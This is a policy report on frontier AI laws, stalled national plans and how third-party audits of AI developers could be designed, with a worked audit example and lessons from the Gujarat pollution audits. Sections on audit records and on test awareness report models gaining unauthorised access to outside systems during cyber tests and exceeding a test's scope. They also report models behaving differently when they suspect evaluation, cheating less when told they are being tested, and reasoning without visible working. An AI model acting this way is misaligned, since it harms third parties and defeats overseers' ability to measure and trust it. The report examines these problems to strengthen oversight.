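| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
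| What a federal equivalent can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

The last row could matter most if the federal government sets its own standard. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act, but only if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least as strict. Developers therefore have a reason to want audits in any federal standard, because without them the Illinois duties would still apply. The September accord probably would not qualify, since none of its four commitments concerns incident reports. Congress could still preempt all three laws, as the White House has urged.

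The accord may still prepare companies for Illinois's audit requirement. If its six signatories hire auditors by the end of 2026 as agreed, they will have a year's practice before the requirement takes effect. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that safety frameworks, their publication and risk assessments recur in both American and international rules.

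### Three plans that stalled

**Australia** came closest to an explicit plan to start with voluntary standards and then make them binding. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", including risk management, testing and human oversight. On the same day he proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. Nine of the ten were almost identical in the two documents, so a company that adopted the voluntary standard would be nearly ready for the law. The tenth voluntary guardrail was for companies to consult the people their systems affected, whereas the tenth mandatory one would require them to show that they complied.

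The government never turned the proposal into a bill. Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws already dealt with the risks. The government dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, relying instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. By then it had also replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with shorter guidance. Nobody had shown whether the voluntary standard worked. The people in charge had changed, and they now prioritized investment and productivity.

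**Canada** introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left later regulations to define them, so businesses and campaigners argued over the bill without knowing which systems it would cover. In September 2023, while the bill was still in Parliament, the government launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI as an interim measure until the law took effect.

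The bill never became law. It was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and ended the parliamentary session, which killed every unfinished government bill. The timing was bad, but two and a half years of disputes over the bill's vagueness and its link to privacy reform had already left it vulnerable. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said he would not bring the Act back in its old form and wanted less emphasis on regulation. The temporary code, which was meant to apply until the law took effect, remained in place.

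**The United Kingdom** promised the narrowest law of the three. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party pledged binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the new government said it would seek to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make companies' existing voluntary testing agreements binding. But the government kept postponing the bill, because it did not want to diverge from the new Trump administration and because of a separate dispute over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work.

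On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing on the grounds that British rules might cut the country off from foreign models. Only days earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies had given the UK another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, following a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They commit developers to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", which would be very hard to enforce as written.

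### What separated the laws from the stalled plans

The two Californian bills offer the most informative comparison because the governor and most of the companies were the same. Newsom vetoed the bill with audits and deployment bans and signed the one built on disclosure. New York's governor insisted on a similar compromise. Legislators in both states succeeded largely by requiring what the leading companies already did. Illinois is the exception, and its legislature's near-unanimous vote for audits suggests that what a legislature will accept can change quickly. The vote followed several months of alarming news about AI, though nobody has shown that the news caused it.

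None of these laws followed a successful voluntary trial, the sequence Hassabis proposes. The EU passed its law before writing the code. California legislated because voluntary practice was uneven, without waiting for proof that the frameworks reduced risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) finds that "not all developers" were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

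Australia and the UK, by contrast, had only a minister's intention, which a successor could drop without Parliament having to repeal anything. Canada had a bill, but it had not yet passed. A plan usually gets a firm date by becoming law, so it is partly circular to conclude that a fixed date makes the difference. A date in force can also slip, as when the Pentagon suspended the one for its cybersecurity certification four months before it arrived.

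Market power may explain some of the pattern. Leaving the EU would be very expensive for developers, and a developer based in California cannot easily avoid that state's law. Ministers in the three countries whose plans stalled had more reason to fear that foreign companies would withhold products. But Illinois passed the toughest of the state laws with a smaller economy than any of those countries. It could do so partly because a company would find it hard to stop serving just one American state.

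There are only seven cases, and they are not independent. New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California, so the evidence is closer to two successes and three failures. With so few cases, market size, party politics, timing or the scope of the bill could each explain the outcomes.

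## What would an independent audit check, and what could it establish?

An independent auditor can determine with fair confidence whether a frontier developer did what it promised. It is harder to judge whether the promises were good enough, and harder still to predict how a model will behave once people are using it. The six companies in the September accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord only requires those auditors to check whether the companies did what they promised.

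### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use the word "audit" for three different jobs, which need different evidence.

| | Model test | Compliance audit | Adequacy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | Did the developer do what it promised in its framework? | Would following the framework keep the risk acceptably low? |
| Main evidence | The model's results on set tasks | Records, interviews and system settings | Risk estimates, reasons for thresholds, evidence that safeguards work |
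| What a good result leaves open | Whether the company acts properly on the results | Whether the promises were strict enough | Whether the company keeps its promises |

An invented developer, Alder, shows how a company can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy review. Alder makes two promises in its safety framework:

- It will repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities before the computing power used to train a model reaches four times the amount at the last tests.
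- Before it releases a model, it will protect the weights to "Level 3". This means that two people must approve each request for access, that the servers limit how much data can leave, and that outside experts have tried to break in during the past six months.

Suppose Alder keeps both promises. It finishes a model in March, lets its staff use it for three months, brings its security up to Level 3 in June, and releases the model the next day. A compliance auditor would pass it. But a thief could have taken the weights in April, when they were just as dangerous and less well protected. The retesting rule also has a gap, because better tools or training methods can make a model more capable with little extra computing power. An adequacy reviewer should object to both rules.

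International risk-management standards provide some criteria for the adequacy review. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a developer justify each threshold and tie it to the likelihood and severity of the harm. The developer should also decide in advance how it will respond to each result, explain what it does when the evidence is inconclusive, and estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. The standards also require enough staff and money to do the work, but most of the frameworks are vague about these resources or don't mention them.

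Reviewers can use these criteria to identify a badly reasoned framework, but two reviewers who agreed about every fact could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Comparing Alder with its competitors wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because in the study of twelve frameworks described earlier, even a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have earned only about half the available marks.

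### Turning promises into checks

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how a compliance audit could work. They call it a "review" because they have voluntary checks in mind. The auditor first decides what would count as keeping each promise, and can do this in three ways.

The cheapest way to audit a company's promises is to grade them as written. Outsiders can easily follow the results, but the results depend heavily on how the auditor reads each sentence. The second way is to break each promise into "controls", specific measures that an auditor can mark as present or absent. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, for example, the controls might be two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The third way is to grade the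 company's procedures on a scale from improvised to fully optimised. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance audit, because the company has to define several levels of performance and compliance needs only one.

To check Alder's first promise, the auditor has to settle what "computing power used to train a model" includes. Developers now do a lot of training after the initial stage, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. The auditor and Alder agree that every stage counts. They should do this before anyone looks at the records, because afterwards Alder will know which reading suits it.

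### Scope, access and records

Next they agree what the auditor may see. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and published documents, which show how the company means to govern itself
- **Procedural:** internal reports, process documents and approval emails, which show whether the procedures exist
- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and observation of people at work, which show whether anyone follows them
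- **Technical:** system logs, test results and the models themselves, which let the auditor check claims directly.

An auditor could learn from Alder's organisation chart who is responsible for retesting, but would need the technical records to find out whether the tests were on time. Suppose Alder last tested its model at 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the next tests are due before the total reaches 8 × 10²⁶. The logs show that Alder then trained the model on 240,000 chips that each averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a day in total, so Alder had 30 days to retest. The test results are dated day 45, so Alder broke its promise by testing 15 days late, when the total had reached about 11 × 10²⁶ operations, 5.5 times the total at the last test.

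Now suppose nobody had defined the term. The initial stage of training ended on day 25, at 7 × 10²⁶ operations, only 3.5 times the earlier amount. Alder could argue that reinforcement learning doesn't count and that no tests were due. The auditor would have the same records but no firm ground for saying Alder broke its promise.

Interviews can uncover facts missing from the logs, such as whether a manager knew that the tests were late. But employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. A company's lawyers may also worry that evidence of a danger the company knew about and neglected would help someone sue it for negligence. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections, and clear instructions about what staff may tell the auditor.

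Sometimes a company finds a problem just by collecting records for an outsider. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search had covered about 0.03% as many transcripts, so an auditor who accepted it as complete would have been badly misled about its scope, even though Anthropic had acted in good faith.

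### Repeating tests and grading the findings

Auditors can't recheck everything, so they usually test a random sample. Suppose Alder's staff made 1,000 requests for access to the weights, and 5% of them went through with only one approval. A random sample of 40 requests would include no faulty ones about 13% of the time. With 60 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. The auditor should report the sample size along with the result, because a clean sample of 40 is weaker evidence than it seems.

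An auditor can check some promises by testing the safeguard directly, for instance by requesting access with one approval and seeing whether the system refuses. Repeating a test of a dangerous capability is riskier. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. An auditor who repeats a developer's experiments needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

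The table shows how the auditor might grade Alder. It includes a third promise, which Alder worded loosely.

| Promise | What the auditor checks | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest before training compute reaches four times the amount at the last tests | Tests finished before 8 × 10²⁶ operations | Chip logs, dated test results | Broken: the tests came at 11 × 10²⁶ |
| Level 3 security before release | All three protections worked on release day | Access records, server settings, the break-in report, the auditor's own attempt | Partly kept: 3 of 60 sampled requests had one approval |
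| Seek outside advice "where appropriate" | Nothing definite | Any advice that Alder sought, and any reasons for not seeking it | Cannot be determined |

Alder can't break the third promise, because Alder decides what is appropriate. If the auditor marked the promise as kept, Alder could improve its next result by making the other two equally vague. "Cannot be determined" is the accurate grade, and publishing the number of such grades would give Alder a reason to make clearer promises.

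Real frameworks contain similar wording. Homewood and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They recommend replacing such clauses with ones that name the events after which the company must consult someone. They also suggest that auditors list every promise that needs a clearer definition.

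### Reporting and follow-up

The auditor has to tell outsiders enough to be useful without revealing details that would help a thief. Companies that hold security certificates often advertise the certificate and show the full report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish more than that, in reports with a standard structure covering scope, conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence readers should place in the result. The public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would see everything.

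Before publication, the company should be able to correct factual errors without gaining control of the conclusions. Alder could point out that the auditor had misread a date, but could not ask for "broken" to be changed to "substantially kept".

Someone then has to act on the findings. Homewood and colleagues describe companies that delay nothing, those that delay actions such as a release until they comply in key areas, and those that delay until they comply in every area. They advise a company to decide before the audit what it will delay and for which failures. A company that wants to resume work may rush out a poor repair, so the auditor would need to return and test it. Alder could fix its access system within a day by making it refuse any request that lacks a second approval. It can't undo a late test, but it could set its training software to stop at the next threshold until someone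 enters the test results.

### How deep should an audit go?

Homewood and colleagues offer companies three levels of ambition. They also discuss which firms could do the work, the subject of the next section.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
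| Publication | Announce that the review happened | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately |
| If the company is in breach | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

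They think that leading developers could already manage either of the first two levels in a first review. The minimalist version would cost little and expose little confidential information, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. An auditor who saw only organisation charts and board minutes could not find Alder's late test. The September accord also requires an assessment of whether a company's control and monitoring systems work as intended, and an auditor needs operational and technical evidence to make it.

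Brundage and colleagues want audits to go well beyond the framework and cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, the security of models and user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The comparison with best practice would bring in part of an adequacy review. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors examine the whole organisation, because a well-behaved model can still do harm if a company stores it badly or if managers ignore warnings about it.

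They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system. They recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.
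- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

At a low level of assurance, Alder's auditor might simply accept the chip logs Alder supplied. A more sceptical auditor would compare them with electricity use, purchase records and what engineers recall. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to be sure that Alder had no other data centre where it was training an undisclosed model, which is a far larger task. Because "no breach found" means something different at each level, an auditor should state the level next to the verdict.

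### What outsiders have examined so far

Outsiders have already done parts of this work at frontier developers. Anthropic has ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for managing information security. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. OpenAI had by then committed to outside audits of its security controls.

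METR has come closest to an adequacy review. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Its assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, described earlier, drew on much more internal information.

METR's (2026) test of Claude Mythos 5.2 was narrower. METR had access to the model through the same kind of interface that customers use, and Anthropic provided answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and some other information. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, which gives a company more influence than a right to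 correct factual errors. METR was assessing how far the model could speed up AI research, so its findings don't establish whether Anthropic followed its policy.

Anthropic has itself disclosed some of the faults that a compliance auditor would look for. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, it admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant risk at that model's level of ability, but it conceded that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists further problems from the August 2026 edition, including one instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, but outsiders can't tell from them what its staff failed to notice.

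### When the finding goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Even a test done shortly before release may have been run on a different version of the model from the one released. According to *cyber lack of security and ai governance*, the early version of Mythos Preview that AISI first examined differed substantially in ability from the final one.

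Their remedy is to attach conditions to each finding and let it lapse when the conditions no longer hold. Alder's auditor might certify the safeguards for one version of a model with a particular set of filters, until Alder changes either. Matters that change slowly, such as governance, would get a thorough periodic assessment. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the settings that change daily. Annual audits alone leave long gaps, and staff may behave better when they know the auditor is coming. Reviews triggered by events can also be far apart, so combining them with scheduled audits works better than using either alone.

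Audits that begin at release come too late for risks inside the company. The August report covers two internal models, one of which Anthropic described as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to thezvi. Staff may be using such a model to write code or run experiments months before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its review of models before internal deployment. An outside auditor could check that this review took place, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use. For Alder, this would mean moving the Level 3 deadline from the day of release to the day the weights first exist.

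### Secrecy and unsettled measurement

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came from a third party. An auditor's notes on Alder's defences would help a thief. Other industries deal with this by making auditors read sensitive files in a secure room, recording which files they open, and giving each team member access to only part of the material. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the summaries, so it would be wise to compare a few of them with the originals.

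When parts of an audit report are kept secret, the public also has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent. A regulator with the full report could, however, at least confirm that the redactions did not change the conclusion.

More access won't solve the problem of measuring risk. A compliance auditor can confirm that Alder ran its biological tests on the promised date, but can't turn a score into a probability of harm if experts disagree about what the score means. Repeating a flawed test won't correct its flaws either. OpenAI described its own risk thresholds as "speculative" in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Auditors could reduce the problem by choosing some of their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and by combining model tests with other evidence, such as trials of the safeguards and records of real incidents.

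### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly seem to detect when they are being audited, a problem auditors don't face with a bank's accounts or a factory's machines. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

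凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, describes two difficulties for auditors. First, a model may consider whether it is being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test before release, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Second, auditors often rely on that text to learn why a model did something, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

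A model that wonders whether it is in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the results were wrong. For a more relevant measure, Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it seemed to do so in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

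Small experiments suggest the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. But an auditor who saw only the labelled version would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate almost fivefold.

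Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. An auditor therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better in tests than in real use.

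Developers and outside testers can also disagree about what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differed over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers revisited the incident in AISI's tests. The two explanations were better training and awareness of being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but might not if the models had merely recognised the test.

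Hsu and Arnesen's comparison points to the most direct remedy, checking test results against behaviour in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. An outside auditor could do the same with a sample of real transcripts, if the company protected its users' privacy. The auditor could also run each test with and without a clue that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish both results. AISI acknowledged that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios in its work on Mythos Preview, and called for a broader set of tests and more research on detecting and reducing test awareness.

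Test awareness matters much less for a compliance audit. It can't change the chip logs used to check whether Alder ran its tests before the computing power quadrupled, or the number of people who approved access to the weights. Until tests of behaviour become more reliable, an adequacy reviewer could give more credit to safeguards like these, which an auditor can check without trusting the model.

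## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

Each company in the September accord will hire its own auditor. Most auditing works this way, from company accounts to food safety. This gives auditors a reason to go easy on their clients, who can hire someone else next year if they dislike a report. The best evidence of how much harm this does comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India, where new rules made the same auditors much more honest.

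### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full one cost about 40,000 to carry out. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a research centre's summary of the experiment, infers that many auditors skipped some of the tests.

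Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system with the board's cooperation. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The rest kept the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
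- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

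| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat checks found that 59% did. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

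Average pollution at plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. The board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

A longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimated the extra cost at about $580 per plant per year, with $400 going to proper audits and $180 to the repeat checks. It valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant, but the figures were so uncertain that the researchers could not rule out a net benefit of zero. They also could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Gujarat adopted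 random assignment across the state in 2015. Plants there pay for their own audits again, but software picks the auditor and the price is fixed.

### Why assignment and repeat checks work together

Duflo and colleagues' 2012 draft includes a simple model of the market. An auditor who lies for a client risks its licence, but may gain a reputation for leniency that brings in more work. An example with invented figures shows how the two effects compare:

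- A lenient auditor's future business is worth $5 million, of which $500,000 comes from its reputation for leniency. It loses all $5 million if a regulator catches it lying.
- A company would have to spend $2 million to correct its safety failings.
- If the auditor reports the failings, the company pays a $3 million fine instead.

If the regulator catches 5% of false reports, lying earns the auditor $500,000 and costs it $250,000 on average, so it would lie without a bribe. If the regulator catches 20%, lying costs $1 million on average, and the company must add $500,000 to the fee to make lying worthwhile. Paying that is still much cheaper than correcting the failings. The company has a reason to correct them only if the regulator catches more than half of all false reports.

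If the government instead assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, the company can no longer offer more for a good report, except as a bribe. The auditor then weighs only its own $500,000 gain against the risk to its licence, and it does better by telling the truth if the regulator catches more than 10% of false reports. Faced with an honest auditor, the company makes the $2 million repair to avoid a $3 million fine. In this example, assignment cuts the detection rate the regulator needs from 50% to 10%.

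### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. A compliance audit of an AI developer is fairly similar to the audits they studied, because another team could check the same chip logs or access requests to see whether the auditor reported them correctly. However, there are only a few developers to audit. If a regulator repeated 20% of audits, chosen at random, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of going five years without a repeat audit. It would be better to recheck 20% of the findings in every audit.

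Tests of AI models are less like the Gujarat audits, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same pipe or chimney with the same technology. Two honest teams testing a model may reach different results because they used different prompts or tools, so a regulator could not treat every disagreement as evidence of a lenient auditor. In a *Lawfare Daily* interview (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI advisor at the US standards agency NIST, said AI regulators must "build the ruler and use it both at the same time" and warned that the public hears "passed" as "safe". Developers could also test their models privately against a published threshold and submit a model only when they knew it would pass.

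An AI developer can put pressure on an auditor even without paying it. METR's unpaid test of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, depended on Anthropic for access. An assigned auditor would therefore need a legal right to see models and records. Otherwise, the developer could give a strict auditor less to look at.

Penalties mattered in Gujarat too. In a parallel experiment, the researchers more than doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. The board cited those plants for more violations, but there was no significant rise in costly penalties or fall in pollution, according to a preliminary analysis. Honest AI audits could have just as little effect in the United States, where no agency has a general power to stop a developer that fails one.

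### Rating agencies and the accounting profession

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the large agencies have charged the companies whose bonds they rate, and a company can choose the agency with the most favourable view. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. By mid-2009, 80% of the obligations that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade, according to International Monetary Fund figures in Duflo and colleagues' draft.

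Poor forecasts of house prices also contributed to those failures, so the 80% figure does not measure the effect of the conflict of interest. Better evidence comes from a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

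American accounting firms used to review one another's work under a board that the profession funded. Deloitte passed Arthur Andersen in one of these reviews around the time that Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company.

In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which comes from compulsory fees. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must do the hiring. Three former SEC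 chairmen had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined, though this overstates the overall rate because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits. Inspection plans can also leak. KPMG hired people from the board who passed on confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff revised some of the files beforehand. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI regulator that relies on surprise checks would need to restrict its staff from moving to the firms they inspect.

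### Five arrangements for AI

The table compares the main options. Some of the ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements on frontier AI.

| Who audits | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor the developer chooses | Weak, because the developer can replace it | Good, if the developer wants a serious audit | Fast | The developer limits what the auditor sees | Low, and open to bargaining |
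| A private auditor the government assigns | Strong, if the developer cannot refuse or bargain | Limited by the number of approved firms | Needs a law first | Auditors may see several rivals' secrets | A fixed fee, plus repeat checks |
| Government examiners | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Hard to recruit on public salaries | Slow to set up | Can handle classified findings | Taxes or compulsory fees |
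| Licensed private verifiers that compete for clients | Depends on the government's willingness to revoke licences | Can pay market salaries and try new methods | Needs a law, then adapts quickly | Spreads secrets among several firms | Competition lowers prices, and perhaps quality |
| An industry-funded body | Depends on its board and on who oversees it | Can borrow developers' staff | Quick to start | One body holds every developer's secrets | The industry shares it |

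The September accord uses the first arrangement. The companies could strengthen it by copying the accounting rules. The independent board committee would hire the auditor for a fixed term, the company would publicly explain any dismissal, and the auditor would sell the company no other services. These changes would make it harder for a company to punish a strict auditor, but it could still choose a lenient one from the start.

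Assigning auditors to developers solves that problem but makes it harder to protect their secrets. An auditor that visited OpenAI one year and Anthropic the next would learn things about each company that would be useful to the other. The regulator could keep separate teams for rival developers, although this would require more auditors.

Government examiners are well suited to tests that involve classified information, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Their funding doesn't have to come from taxes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and recovers most of its budget from the industry through compulsory fees. A utility cannot withhold its fees because it dislikes an inspection, so paying them gives it no control over the result, as is true of the plants in Gujarat today.

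These arrangements can also work together. A government could license private firms, assign one to each developer at a fixed fee, and have its own examiners repeat some of the work.

### Licensed verifiers and California's SB 813

Under a "regulatory market", the government sets the outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from a private regulator it has licensed. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) includes regulatory markets among the legal structures needed to make and enforce rules for AI. In Ball's version, described earlier, participation is voluntary for developers.

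California has now passed a law to designate such private bodies. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. A California Legislature analysis lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, as the bill's source. The original bill let the attorney general designate the bodies for three-year terms, but it stalled in committee that May. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2026 version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one reflecting emerging best practice.

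The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6, and nobody in the Senate opposed it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors as part of the new framework, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California has until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. From that date, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from auditing the controls and systems that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). By then, the accord's auditors should have been working for two years and Illinois's for one. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set up its own auditing regime while national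 and international standards were still developing.

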